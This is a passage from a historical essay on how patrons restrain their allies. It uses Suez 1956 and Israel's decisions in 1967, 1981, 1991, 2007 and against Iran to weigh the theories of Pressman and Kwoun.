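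On 25 September Macmillan also spent at least 35 minutes with Eisenhower, whom he had known in North Africa during the war. They reminisced and talked about golf, but hardly mentioned Egypt. The British ambassador, Roger Makins, who was present, told Horne years later that this had amazed him. Macmillan nevertheless assured Eden that Eisenhower would "lie doggo", meaning keep quiet and let Britain act.

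Eisenhower also missed an opportunity at the meeting. He knew Britain was preparing for war, and he was talking to the minister responsible for its currency. If he had said then that Britain could expect no help with the pound after an attack, Macmillan would have found it much harder to misread him. Instead, the British government had American objections in writing and the impression that it could ignore them without serious consequences.

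### How sterling and oil forced a halt

The pound was vulnerable because the government had fixed its value at $2.80. When holders of pounds sold them, the Bank of England had to buy them with dollars from its reserves. Since the late 1940s the Bank had tried to keep at least $2 billion in reserve, because it believed traders would take anything lower as a sign that Britain might have to devalue. The government published the reserves every month, so it could not hide a fall for long.

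Boughton notes that Britain earned more abroad than it spent throughout 1956 and 1957. The danger to sterling came almost entirely from people moving money out of it in case its value fell. The war gave them more reason to do so, and it also raised the dollar cost of Britain's oil. Egypt had blocked the canal, and on 3 November saboteurs had damaged three pumping stations on the pipeline through Syria, so Britain would now have to buy oil from the Americas just as it was running out of dollars.

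American officials saw the opportunity quickly. On 1 November Dulles told his brother Allen, the head of the CIA, that Britain and France would soon feel economic pressure (Kunz, 1990). Three days later, officials discussed whether to call together an emergency committee that could arrange oil for Europe. They thought oil was "one of the best cards we had" and agreed to "play hard-to-get" until the Europeans asked for help, according to the record kept by Douglas MacArthur II, a State Department official (*Memorandum of a Conversation, Executive Office Building, Washington, November 4, 1956*; MacArthur, 1956).

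During the run on the pound, Humphrey and his colleagues only had to withhold American support and keep Britain from drawing on the IMF. Horne found no evidence in the published American papers that Washington had started the run. He writes that when Macmillan learned that oil would be withheld too, he threw up his hands and said, "Oil sanctions! That finishes it!"

The British cabinet accepted a ceasefire on the morning of 6 November, when its troops had been ashore for barely a day. In *We can furnish a lot of fig leaves*, Renwick (1996) writes that the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, asked for two more days to take the rest of the canal. Eden told him that Britain could not withstand American pressure on the pound.

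Historians still dispute what Macmillan told the cabinet about that pressure. Kunz, drawing on memoirs and biographies, writes that Macmillan reported a loss of £100 million ($280 million) in one week when the true loss was $85 million, and concludes that he knowingly misled his colleagues. Later research in the Treasury's files has cast doubt on the claim that he lied about the reserves. Britain had about $2,244 million in reserves at the end of October, so a loss of $85 million left it well above the $2 billion floor, but a loss of $280 million would have taken it below.

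If Kunz is right, Britain stopped partly because ministers believed the damage was three times as bad as it was. Even on the correct figure, they could expect to reach the floor within about three weeks, with no help in sight. Other pressures affected the decision. The UN General Assembly had demanded a ceasefire on 2 November, the Soviet Union was making threats, and Israel and Egypt had almost stopped fighting, which removed the official reason for the landing. But Eden later wrote that the run on the pound was a greater danger than the Soviet threats, and Horne reports that what mattered to Macmillan was the lack of American support.

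### Withdrawal in return for credit

Macmillan thought the ceasefire would be enough to get American help, but the United States also insisted on withdrawal. In mid-November he told the American ambassador, Winthrop Aldrich, that he hoped to borrow about $600 million against American securities the British Treasury owned and to get another $400 or $500 million from the IMF. Aldrich reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that Macmillan suggested British troops might start leaving as UN troops arrived, provided the UN protected the canal and a satisfactory arrangement for running it followed. Washington gave Aldrich nothing new to offer in reply.

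Macmillan then appealed to Humphrey directly, warning in a telegram of 22 November that an economic disaster would be a major victory for the communists (The National Archives, *Suez and the United States*). Humphrey replied that the United States would help once Britain was "conforming to rather than defying the United Nations".

The reserves meanwhile kept falling. Kunz puts the loss at $200 million by 16 November. In November as a whole Britain lost $279 million, which left $1,965 million, according to Macmillan's statement to the House of Commons in Hansard (1956), the official record of parliamentary debates. Time's *Worse to Come* called it the largest monthly fall in five years. From August to November Britain lost $616 million, or 26 per cent of its initial reserves, according to the answer in Hansard's *gold and dollar reserves* (1956). That total excludes the proceeds of asset sales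 in Trinidad, which had raised the published figures.

Macmillan had to announce the November figure on 4 December, and he needed to announce a rescue with it. Washington eased the pressure on oil first. A telegram in the State Department files shows that Washington timed an oil announcement for 30 November, hoping to help Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, in his talks about Suez with his French counterpart. On 3 December Britain announced that it would withdraw, and the cabinet set a deadline of 22 December.

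Humphrey met Macmillan's representatives that day. He began by arguing, as he had for weeks, against a large IMF loan, then abruptly proposed that Britain draw $561 million at once and arrange the right to draw another $739 million. The total of $1.3 billion was more than Macmillan had asked Aldrich for. Humphrey wanted it large enough to convince traders that they could not win by betting against the pound. The IMF's board approved it on 10 December, as Hansard records, although the fund's rules barred loans to finance a large and sustained outflow of capital.

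The size of the rescue shows that the United States also had much to lose from a collapse of sterling. Its refusal to help was still believable because it required no action, did the United States little harm in the first few weeks and was easy to reverse. An American general's threat in 1968 to pull troops out of South Korea had none of these advantages.

The same pressure would not have worked directly on France or Israel. Neither had a convertible currency, and Boughton finds that speculation hardly affected them. France had also arranged an IMF credit in October, before the attack. France stopped because its forces were operating jointly with Britain's and could not easily continue without them. Israel held parts of Sinai and Gaza until March 1957, when it withdrew after further American pressure.

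### Pressman's explanation, and how it changed

Pressman used Suez to ask why patrons sometimes succeed in restraining allies and sometimes fail. Power alone doesn't explain why Britain attacked, and the idea that shared norms and institutions protect weaker allies from coercion doesn't explain why it then had to withdraw.

In his 2002 thesis, Pressman proposed a "rational restraint theory" modelled on theories of deterrence. A state deters an enemy if it has the means to carry out a threat, cares enough to do so and makes this clear. He argued that the same three factors explained the outcomes in Iran in 1951, Indochina in 1954 and Suez better than power, alliance norms or domestic opinion did. At Suez, Washington's means hardly changed between September and November, but after the attack it had stronger reasons to act and communicated much more clearly.

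In *Warring Friends* (2008), Pressman focuses on whether the stronger ally mobilises its power. Having more money and troops is not enough to restrain an ally, because patrons often rely on talk alone. He argues that a patron mobilises its resources when its ally has not deceived it about the disputed policy, its own leaders agree on restraint, and using its power serves its highest national security objectives. The patron may also have to offer the ally an alternative to the disputed policy, which can take money or effort.

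The thesis and the book overlap, but the thesis is mainly about what the restraining state communicates to its ally. The book also examines what the ally hides from the restraining state, and what within the patron's government might keep it from using its power. It therefore gives domestic politics a larger role, though it focuses more on agreement among leaders than on public opinion. Pressman also treats an alliance's institutions as tools for its stronger member. In 1956, for example, the oil committee was a means of helping Europe that Washington could leave idle.

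The American response after 29 October fits the book well. Eisenhower knew what his allies had done, and he and his main advisers agreed on how to respond. Kingseed notes in *Eisenhower and the Suez Crisis of 1956*, however, that Eisenhower faced contentious military chiefs and political opposition in an election year. Britain could also present a new UN force as a substitute for its own troops.

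The theory explains August and September less well. The Sèvres agreement explains why Washington could not respond to the final plan, but Eden had written openly about his preparations two months earlier. Washington knew enough then to threaten the pound but chose not to, probably because Eisenhower still hoped diplomacy would work and was reluctant to threaten a close ally over a war it might never start. Pressman could attribute this to national security objectives, which shifted once the attack began. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any failure to use power can be explained by a patron's other priorities. The condition about national security objectives is most convincing where documents written before the outcome show what those priorities were, as MacArthur's record of 4 November does.

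### Iran in 1951 and Indochina in 1954

Britain had faced a similar choice five years before Suez and had given way to the United States. In 1951 Iran nationalised the British-owned oil industry, and Clement Attlee's government considered seizing the refinery at Abadan. The Truman administration opposed an invasion unless British lives were in danger or Iran was falling to the communists, and it sent Averell Harriman to mediate. In September Attlee's cabinet decided against force, largely because it thought a break with the United States over Iran would be too damaging.

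Britain had not hidden its plans for Abadan, and Washington had objected to them early. Washington restrained Britain only from open military action, and in 1953 the two governments helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh. While in opposition, the Conservatives had attacked Attlee for giving up Abadan, which may have made Eden's government less willing to ask for American approval in 1956.

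In 1954 Britain, the weaker ally, restrained the United States. Vietnamese communist forces had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam, and France asked the United States to intervene. The Eisenhower administration would do so only if Britain joined in. Britain refused, the Americans stayed out and the garrison fell in May.

Britain could not have stopped the United States from sending bombers. In Pressman's account, a strong state can ignore a weaker ally's objections if it mobilises its power to do so, as the United States did in 2003 when France, Germany, Saudi Arabia and Turkey tried to prevent the invasion of Iraq. In 1954 American leaders were less united. Leading members of Congress had told Dulles they would not support intervention without allies, which gave Britain an effective veto. Eisenhower may also have been partly willing to stay out and welcomed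 a reason to do so.

### Kwoun and the older quarrel over empire

Kwoun argues that a patron restrains its ally publicly when the attack would set a harmful precedent in a separate, older dispute between the two. At Suez, the obvious candidate for that dispute is colonial policy. *Transatlantic Brinksmanship*, a study of Anglo-American relations from 1953 to 1956, argues that Eisenhower and Dulles had adopted anti-colonial policies in the developing world that were leading to conflict with Britain well before Nasser nationalized the canal.

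If Kwoun is right, American officials should have worried about how an attack would affect that older colonial dispute even before they knew about the deception. Eisenhower's letter of 2 September supports this, since he was already warning Eden about opinion across Asia and Africa. In MacArthur's record, the main objection to arranging oil for Europe was that working closely with Britain and France would damage the American position with Asian and African countries. Neither document proves that the colonial dispute caused the pressure, because a government worried only about Soviet influence in the Middle East would also have cared about Arab opinion.

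Hungary is weaker evidence than it seems, because it linked Suez to a separate issue but not to an older dispute within the alliance. The allies broadly agreed about Hungary. Soviet troops were suppressing an uprising there while Britain and France attacked Egypt, and Washington could hardly condemn one intervention and excuse the other. The State Department's *The Israeli Invasion of Sinai and the Anglo-French Ultimatum, October 29–30* records that Dulles lamented the timing and compared the two interventions when he and Eisenhower discussed a message to Eden on 30 October.

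Pressman's explanation depends more on what Washington knew. It implies that Washington would probably have threatened Britain's finances if it had learned of the Sèvres agreement before the attack. His case would be much stronger if records showed that American officials prepared such a threat in October and dropped it because they believed British assurances. If Kwoun is right, full disclosure would have made little difference to American opposition, because an openly planned attack would have set the same precedent. Washington's restrained tone in September is hard to explain on either account. It already had a good deal of information and had linked the crisis to colonial opinion, but it did not use its financial power or confront Britain in public.

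The public side of the campaign favours Kwoun's explanation. Humphrey could have refused credit in private, and the pound would have fallen just as fast. But Eisenhower criticised his allies in a broadcast, and the United States put its own ceasefire resolution before the UN General Assembly. This makes most sense if he also wanted other governments to see where the United States stood.

The four weeks after the ceasefire help to distinguish Kwoun's motive from a simple fear of entrapment. The danger of a wider war fell sharply when the shooting stopped on the night of 6 November. If that danger had been the main American concern, Washington could have released credit and oil then. It withheld both until Britain had committed to leaving Egypt, or was about to. Some risk remained while British and French troops were in Egypt, because Moscow was talking of sending volunteers to help Nasser.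 The best evidence for choosing between the two motives would be minutes showing whether Humphrey and his colleagues held out in November because of those volunteers or because of how a continued occupation would look in Asia and Africa.

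## Israel: held back in 1991, not held back in 1967, 1981 and 2007

In 1957 the Eisenhower administration promised to support Israel's right to use the Strait of Tiran, the sea route to its southern port of Eilat, to get Israel to leave the Sinai peninsula after the Suez war. Ten years later Gamal Abdel Nasser moved Egyptian troops back into Sinai and asked the UN force there to leave. On 22 May 1967 he announced that he was closing the strait to Israeli ships. For the next two weeks the United States urged Israel not to strike first, and the Soviet Union gave Egypt the same advice. Egypt held off, but Israel attacked on 5 June.

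### Two patrons in 1967

Egypt may have come close to attacking too. Michael Oren's *Six Days of War* (2002) describes a plan, code-named Dawn, for air strikes on Israel at first light on 27 May. Abba Eban, the Israeli foreign minister, had arrived in Washington two days earlier with an assessment that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Three American intelligence agencies rejected the Israeli evidence, according to New Politics, but American officials still passed the warning on. Nasser said after the war that President Lyndon Johnson had asked him, through the Egyptian ambassador, not to fire first. The Soviet ambassador had brought him the same request at 3:30 a.m.

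In Oren's account, Nasser then called off the air strikes, partly because the messages suggested that Israel knew about them. That account relies to some extent on the memories of Egyptian officers, who had reason to say after their defeat that politicians had held them back, so it is uncertain how close Egypt came to attacking.

Nasser could wait because he had already gained what he wanted in Sinai and at the strait. Starting a war also risked bringing in the United States, and only the Soviet Union could protect him from that. On 2 June he told his commanders to expect an Israeli attack within two or three days and to absorb it before hitting back. The head of the air force protested that the first blow might cripple his planes.

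Waiting hurt Israel. The reservists it had called up made up much of its workforce, and on 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt. Johnson needed to offer Israel another way to reopen the strait, so he took up a British proposal that seafaring nations declare it an international waterway. They might also send warships to back up the declaration.

Johnson explained this to Eban on 26 May. He said he could do nothing without Congress, and twice told him that "Israel will not be alone unless it decides to go it alone." Two days later the Israeli cabinet postponed military action. According to the U.S. Department of State, Eban told the American ambassador that the ministers had done so largely because of his report from Washington. The warning and the naval plan therefore held Israel back for about a week.

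The naval plan then stalled. American diplomats did not receive a draft declaration to show other governments until 31 May, and nobody had settled who would supply the ships. Dennis Ross, a former American negotiator, told a Washington Institute audience that Johnson was so slow because of the pressure of Vietnam and the attitude of national security officials towards Israel. As the plan lost credibility, Israel had less reason to wait for it.

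Johnson's threat to leave Israel to fight alone was also weaker than it sounded, because an ally that expects to win has little to fear from doing so. American intelligence expected Israel to win, and the CIA correctly predicted the war's timing, length and outcome. Johnson shared the forecast with Eban, telling him, "You will whip the hell out of them," according to the History News Network. The forecast also made Johnson less afraid of entrapment, since he would probably not have to choose between rescuing Israel and watching it lose.

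Israel also needed no supplies for a short war. It already had its aircraft, most of them French. Charles de Gaulle, the French president, had also warned Eban not to shoot first. He cut off arms deliveries at the start of June, too late to affect the six-day war.

### Had the warning softened by June?

Historians have long argued over whether Johnson gave Israel a "green light". William Quandt, who later worked on the Middle East at the White House, argued in a 1992 article that Johnson's red light had turned yellow by early June. Much of the evidence concerns Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Amit met Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, in Washington on 1 June, said he would recommend war, and returned home believing that the Americans would not object. In a letter to the Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, on 3 June, Johnson repeated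 the sentence about going it alone but also mentioned that his officials had fully exchanged views with Amit.

The State Department's editor found no record that Johnson gave permission, but thinks the Israelis may well have concluded that he "would not be unduly disturbed" if they attacked. Origins (2017), a history magazine, notes that many American diplomats in the region kept counselling peace, as instructed, and that Johnson privately regretted the war. It suggests that officials at different levels sent different messages and that Israeli leaders took some of them as encouragement.

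That seems the best reading of the evidence. Johnson never withdrew his warning, but he never attached a penalty to it. By 3 June, Eshkol had been hearing for more than a week that the Americans would disapprove of an attack, but not what they would do in response.

American diplomacy with Egypt may even have hurried Israel's attack. Nasser had agreed to send his vice president to Washington, and a compromise reached there might have left Egyptian troops in Sinai. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow wrote that it was urgent to decide whether to tell the Israelis about the visit, since their intelligence would probably find out anyway (the State Department's *Prewar Crisis, May 15–June 4, 1967*). The war began before the vice president could travel.

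The United States penalized Israel only lightly for attacking in 1967. It suspended military shipments to both sides during the fighting. But it did not demand an immediate Israeli withdrawal, as Eisenhower had after Suez, because officials did not want to force Israel to withdraw without a peace settlement (Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1967 Arab-Israeli War*).

Egypt suffered far more for obeying its patron. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground on the first morning, and the Soviet Union had to rearm Egypt massively. Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had both tried to hold back their clients, but neither could assure the other side that his own client would wait. An ally that agrees to let its enemy move first risks the same kind of loss.

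In October 1973 Israel accepted the risk of being attacked first. A few hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, Prime Minister Golda Meir refused her chief of staff's request for a pre-emptive air strike because she feared that Israel would then get no American help. Israel was soon running short of ammunition and aircraft, and an American airlift began the following week. Israel's need for resupply in a longer war gave the United States leverage it had lacked in 1967.

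### The missiles of January 1991

Israeli doctrine calls for striking first or, failing that, retaliating quickly. *Israel and the Conflict* (Shlaim, 1994) describes the 1991 Gulf War as unique in Israel's military history because Israel chose not to respond to a direct attack. This restraint is more surprising because the prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, led the most right-wing government in Israel's history up to that time.

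Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. President George H. W. Bush assembled a coalition to expel it that included Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, and he feared that these Arab states would leave if they were fighting on the same side as Israel. Saddam Hussein, the Iraqi ruler, therefore had a strong reason to provoke Israel into the war, since doing so could split the coalition.

On 17 September 1990, four months before the fighting, Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, asked Moshe Arens, his Israeli counterpart, to ensure that Israel neither pre-empted an Iraqi attack nor responded to one. Arens said the next day that Israel surely had the right to respond. Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, replied "Not necessarily" and said that the United States would prefer to deal with the missile bases itself.

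Four days before the bombing of Iraq began in January 1991, two senior American officials, Lawrence Eagleburger and Paul Wolfowitz, came to Israel. According to Arens, in *27 years since the Gulf War*, they promised that American forces would remove the threat from Iraq's Scud missiles within days and that, if they failed, Washington would accept an Israeli response. The delegation also offered four batteries of Patriot air-defence missiles on condition that Israel promise not to attack Iraq, even if Iraq attacked first. Avihu Ben-Nun, who commanded the Israeli air force, said that Israel refused the condition and got the Patriots without it once missiles were falling (Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Tells of Shock That Bush Left Hussein in Power*).

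The first eight missiles came on the morning of 18 January, and five hit populated areas in Tel Aviv and Haifa, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. Arens told Israeli television, "We will react, certainly" (Los Angeles Times' *Grim Warning by Israel*). Iraq fired 39 Scuds at Israel over five and a half weeks. They damaged a great deal of property but directly killed at most two people.

### Codes, corridors and delays

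Israeli jets could reach the missile sites in about an hour, but the sky over western Iraq was full of coalition aircraft. Military aircraft tell friend from enemy with a system called Identification Friend or Foe, in which one aircraft or radar sends a signal and the other aircraft automatically answers with a code agreed in advance. The United States did not give Israel the codes, so coalition pilots might have mistaken Israeli planes for enemies and shot them down.

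The Americans withheld more than the codes. Arens recalls in Israel Hayom's *The real Yitzhak Shamir* that they also refused joint reconnaissance flights and access to satellite photographs, which left Israel with little intelligence about its targets. The Washington Institute's *Easy on the Stick* (2003) adds that they did not keep any of the airspace clear for set periods, a step that would have allowed a limited raid even without the codes.

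The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Lacked U.S. Codes to Protect Its Jets* reported that an American military official denied that this was pressure, saying that the coalition had enough trouble coordinating its own aircraft. It also reported that the administration soon agreed to clear an air corridor if later missiles caused serious casualties, after a pro-Israel lobbyist complained to Senator Arlen Specter and Specter complained to the White House. Israel would tell the American air attaché in Tel Aviv, who would tell the command in Riyadh, which would have the airspace cleared.

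This informal understanding probably made Israeli restraint easier to sustain. Shamir could tell his ministers that Israel could still strike if it suffered serious loss of life, while Washington would get warning of any raid and a chance to argue against it. Nobody seems to have defined how many deaths would count as serious.

Withholding the codes was dangerous for the Americans too. David Ivri, the senior official in Israel's defence ministry, told Cheney he feared "another flying Liberty". He meant the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked during the 1967 war, killing 34 of the crew. Israel said it had mistaken the ship for an Egyptian one. The Americans were betting that Israel would not send planes into that airspace without coordination. If it had, the two sides might have shot at each other.

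By early February Arens wanted to land commandos in western Iraq, with attack helicopters and air cover, but he still needed to coordinate with the Americans. He flew to Washington and met Bush on 11 February. Bush asked what the Israeli air force could do that the American one could not. Arens did not want to reveal the plan, so he said only that Israel would use other means. Later that day Cheney told him that American forces would leave the area to Israel if it acted.

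Cheney stalled without ever saying no. In interviews described in the Jerusalem Post's *Revealed*, Arens recalled that Cheney first said he needed to consult Bush, then promised to send an air force officer to coordinate, sent him late, and then asked to replace him with another. Kennedy had also stalled Chiang Kai-shek in 1962 by postponing his answers, but Cheney needed to gain only the few weeks until the war ended on 28 February.

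### What Washington did in Israel's place

American and allied aircraft flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. The sorties achieved little because the Iraqis hid their mobile launchers in gullies and under bridges, put out decoys, and could set up and fire in under half an hour. Pilots saw launchers on 42 occasions but could aim well enough to drop bombs on only eight of them, according to *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*, a RAND study. The study quotes a postwar survey that found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any mobile launcher.

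Israel's threat to hunt the launchers itself led the Americans to send ground teams into western Iraq. General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the coalition's forces, thought the desert was too big for such teams to search, but Cheney overruled him after hearing what Israel was planning. American special forces began the hunt on 7 February, joining British teams who had been there since 20 January.

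Iraq fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week of the war and 1.5 a day afterwards. But after that week it fired at Israel about as often as at the Arab states, even though the missiles aimed at Saudi Arabia came from southern Iraq, where the teams did not operate. The RAND study concludes that the teams did not seriously reduce the threat.

It still calls the hunt a strategic success, because sending such valuable troops and aircraft appears to have convinced Israel that it did not need to act. This may have been true of Shamir but not of Arens, who stepped up preparations for his own raid after the American teams arrived.

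The Patriots had a similar record. The Americans sent the batteries with crews to operate them, and Israel eventually had six. Arens says they failed to intercept a single Scud, but Bush believed they were working and used this as a reason for Israel to hold back. Few Israelis knew of the failure at the time. A substitute for military action can calm an ally for some weeks even if it does not work, as long as the ally can bear the attacks it was supposed to stop.

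### What the Israelis themselves credited

The men who made the decision gave different reasons. Ben-Nun, who would have led an air attack, emphasised the codes. He said that he and his colleagues had to decide every day whether to respond, and that they carried out none of their plans "because the Americans made sure we didn't get" the codes. James Baker, then the American secretary of state, agreed in his memoirs that Israel would eventually have hit back if it had received them. Unlike Baker, Ben-Nun had no interest in showing that American policy worked.

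Shamir said in a 1995 interview that he held back because bombing without coordination would have been too risky and would have done Israel serious political harm in Washington. Ehud Barak, then the deputy chief of staff, remembered him slamming his hand on the table and refusing to give Saddam an excuse to break the coalition. Arens thought Shamir also hoped that the United States would soften its line on Israeli settlements in the West Bank and Gaza in return.

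The chief of staff, Dan Shomron, presented Arens with a plan of attack and then privately advised Shamir against it. Arens learned of this advice only years later. Shomron told interviewers that the plan and the advice were "two sides of the same coin", since a soldier has to prepare an operation and also say whether it makes sense. He thought that angering the Americans and perhaps disturbing the coalition outweighed what a raid could achieve. Like the South Korean generals in 1968, Shomron helped the patron from inside the ally's own command, though by giving advice rather than delaying an order.

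Arens changed his mind during the war. He recalls agreeing at first that air action was effectively impossible without the codes and that a few Israeli bombs would add little to the coalition's bombing. According to Deseret News' *End of Gulf War Surprised Israel*, he writes in his memoirs that he approved a massive air strike as early as 1 February but that Shamir delayed it.

The lack of codes explains Israel's restraint in the first weeks better than in the last ones. After Cheney said that American forces would clear the area, the lack of codes was no longer a sufficient reason not to attack, but Shamir still hesitated. From then on, the political consequences of an attack, Shomron's advice and American delays must have been the main restraints. The Wilson Center likewise concludes that the Israeli government considered an operation twice and gave way to heavy pressure from Bush.

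Even so, Israel's restraint might not have lasted. On 27 February Shamir allowed the air force to test how Jordan would react to Israeli planes crossing its territory, but bad weather stopped the flight. He also said that heavy losses or unconventional weapons would have forced him to respond. On 25 February a Scud had killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks in Saudi Arabia. A similar hit on a block of flats in Tel Aviv would very likely have brought Israel into the war, whatever the Americans offered.

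### What Israel got for holding back

Bush's main argument, that an Israeli attack would break the coalition, was weaker than he made it sound. Arens writes that King Fahd of Saudi Arabia had told Baker in November 1990 that his forces would keep fighting beside the Americans if Israel defended itself, and that nobody informed Israel. By 21 January Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria had said that Israeli retaliation would not force Arab states out of the coalition (Institute for Palestine Studies' *Monday, January 21, 1991*). Those governments might have found the promise hard to keep once Israeli planes were bombing an Arab country, so Bush's caution was reasonable. But an ally that later learns its patron withheld information has less reason to listen next time.

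The money was also less than Israel wanted. In February Arens had suggested $910 million to cover the costs of the war, but Congress authorised $650 million in the *Emergency Supplemental Assistance for Israel Act of 1991*. As part of the deal, Israel agreed to wait until September before asking for American guarantees on $10 billion of loans to resettle immigrants, according to JTA's *House Panel Backs 650 Million in Additional U.S. Aid for Israel*. In September Bush had Congress postpone the guarantees again because he objected to the settlements that Shamir had hoped to protect.

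Some in Israel had expected restraint to bring later benefits. The Los Angeles Times' *Israel Wins Politically by Staying Out of War* (1991) described a government weighing a raid against the goodwill it was earning in the United States. But the crisis also left Israel worried about its place in American policy. The historian David Tal argues that Israel's exclusion from military coordination increased its fears of estrangement from the United States.

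Before the 2003 war with Iraq, the Washington Institute doubted that withholding codes would restrain Israel a second time. Israel by then had a reconnaissance satellite and better long-range aircraft. Many Israelis believed that restraint in 1991 had weakened their deterrent, and fewer were willing to hold back again. Iraq fired no missiles at Israel during the war, so the Institute's doubt was never tested.

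### 1981: a strike that needed nothing from Washington that day

Israel had attacked Iraq ten years before the Gulf War without asking anyone for codes. On 7 June 1981 eight F-16s flew about 1,000 kilometres, mostly over Saudi Arabia, and destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Menachem Begin, the prime minister, believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. The Israelis wanted to hit it before it started running, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material. American planners had worried about the same thing when they considered raiding China's nuclear sites in 1963. The start-up date gave Begin a deadline, and he became less interested in further diplomacy as it approached.

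Israel did depend on the United States for the aircraft. It received its F-16s early because Iran's revolutionary government had cancelled the shah's order. But once Israel had them, Washington could no longer withhold them. With extra fuel tanks, they could reach Baghdad and return without refuelling in the air. The only air forces in the way were Arab, and none intercepted them.

A 1952 agreement allowed Israel to use American weapons only for legitimate self-defence. Much like a consent clause, it gave Washington grounds to complain about an attack but no way to stop the planes from taking off. In the year before Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Israeli officials repeatedly raised the reactor with the Americans. Prime Minister Menachem Begin did not tell President Ronald Reagan that he was about to bomb it, so Begin avoided a refusal and Reagan could truthfully say he had not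 known.

The punishment was mild and short. Reagan held up a delivery of four F-16s. In July, after Israel bombed Beirut, he extended the suspension to other aircraft, and in August he released them all. The United States voted for a UN Security Council resolution that strongly condemned the attack, after making sure it contained no sanctions. Bob Woodward's *Veil* (1987) reports that the CIA also restricted Israel's access to satellite photographs after concluding that the photographs had probably helped with the raid. This was the more practical response because it removed something Israel might need for another long-range strike.

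American opinion of the raid improved with time. In 1991, just after spending weeks keeping Israel out of Iraq, Cheney gave Ivri, who had commanded the air force in 1981, a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor with a note thanking him for making the Gulf War easier. But in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues from Iraqi sources that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that the attack led Saddam to start a secret and much more determined nuclear weapons programme. Israeli leaders could still conclude from the American reaction that a successful strike on a reactor would only delay deliveries by a few months, and that the Americans might later thank them for it.

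### 2007: a patron that offered diplomacy

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, went to Washington with photographs of a nearly finished nuclear reactor in the desert of eastern Syria. The reactor closely resembled one in North Korea. This time Israel had told its patron everything, and Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor.

Bush describes his decision in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010). His intelligence agencies had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the plants it would need to turn the reactor's fuel into a bomb. The United States had invaded Iraq four years earlier on bad intelligence about weapons, and Bush told Olmert in July that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his agencies said it had a weapons programme.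 He proposed instead to expose the reactor publicly and demand, under threat of force, that Syria dismantle it.

Olmert said he found this strategy very disturbing. Exposure would have warned Bashar al-Assad, the Syrian president, who could then have put civilians on the site, strengthened its air defences or started the reactor while inspectors argued.

Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5–6 September. They needed no tankers, codes or further American weapons, because Syria borders Israel and no American aircraft were flying over it. Israel did need the raid kept quiet, so that Assad could pretend nothing important had happened and would feel less pressure to retaliate. It said nothing about the raid, and Washington also kept quiet for more than seven months. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, concluded that the building was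 very likely a reactor.

Bush wrote that he had not given Olmert a green light and that Olmert had not asked for one. But Robert Gates, his defence secretary, wrote in *Duty* that Bush effectively gave Israel permission by not confronting Olmert. Gates had wanted Bush to warn Olmert bluntly that acting alone would endanger Israel's whole relationship with the United States. Dick Cheney, by then vice president, wanted to strike the reactor or let Israel do it.

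Elliott Abrams, who handled the Middle East on Bush's staff, supports Gates on this point. He recalled in a 2013 article that Bush admired Olmert's resolve after their July call and told his officials to keep the matter secret. Abrams saw no attempt to stop the Israelis. Bush had declined to attack and offered diplomacy instead, but he did not threaten Olmert to make him accept it. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the United States could have held Israel back in 2007. It shows only that an offer of diplomacy was not enough when Israel could carry out the strike alone.

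### Iran

Iran's nuclear sites were farther away and better protected, so Israel had to ask the United States for help. In 2008 it requested powerful bunker-busting bombs, refuelling equipment and permission to fly over Iraq, whose airspace American forces controlled. David Sanger reported in the *New York Times* in January 2009 that George W. Bush had deflected the request for bombs and flatly refused the overflight. Bush instead told the Israelis about a covert American effort to sabotage the Iranian programme.

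President Barack Obama, who took office that month, relied more on reassurance and on substitutes for an attack. He imposed severe sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, said in 2012 that he would not let Iran get a nuclear weapon, and negotiated limits on its nuclear programme in 2015. Several of Israel's own security chiefs, including Dagan, opposed an attack in those years. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium well beyond the agreement's limits.

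The physical obstacles had shrunk by 2025. American forces no longer controlled Iraqi airspace, and Israeli strikes in October 2024 had badly damaged Iran's air defences. Trump, back in office and negotiating with Iran, said in late May that he had asked Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister, not to attack during the talks. Israel attacked on 13 June. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the attack unilateral, but Trump said that November that he had been "very much in charge" of it. Trump may have consented before the attack, or he may have claimed credit afterwards because it succeeded.

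Israel still lacked the bombs and heavy bombers to destroy Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. On 22 June American aircraft bombed it with weapons that Washington had never given Israel. Withholding those weapons had limited what Israel could do alone, but it also meant that only the United States could complete the attack Israel had begun. On 24 June, after announcing a ceasefire, Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home, and Netanyahu cut back a raid already in the air.

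On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran together, after Washington had spent much of the previous two decades trying to prevent or postpone an Israeli attack. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April.

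## What statistical studies of alliances find

The history of a single crisis can show how a patron held back its ally, but not how often patrons succeed. Historians also write mostly about crises that became wars or nearly did. Political scientists have therefore compiled records of hundreds of crises, and of thousands of smaller threats and clashes since 1816. They use these records to study whether having an ally makes a state more or less likely to use force.

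In theory, a promise of help could embolden a state, and the fear of losing that help could restrain it. An average effect near zero could therefore mean that alliances hardly matter, or that they embolden some states and restrain others.

### Why restraint is hard to count

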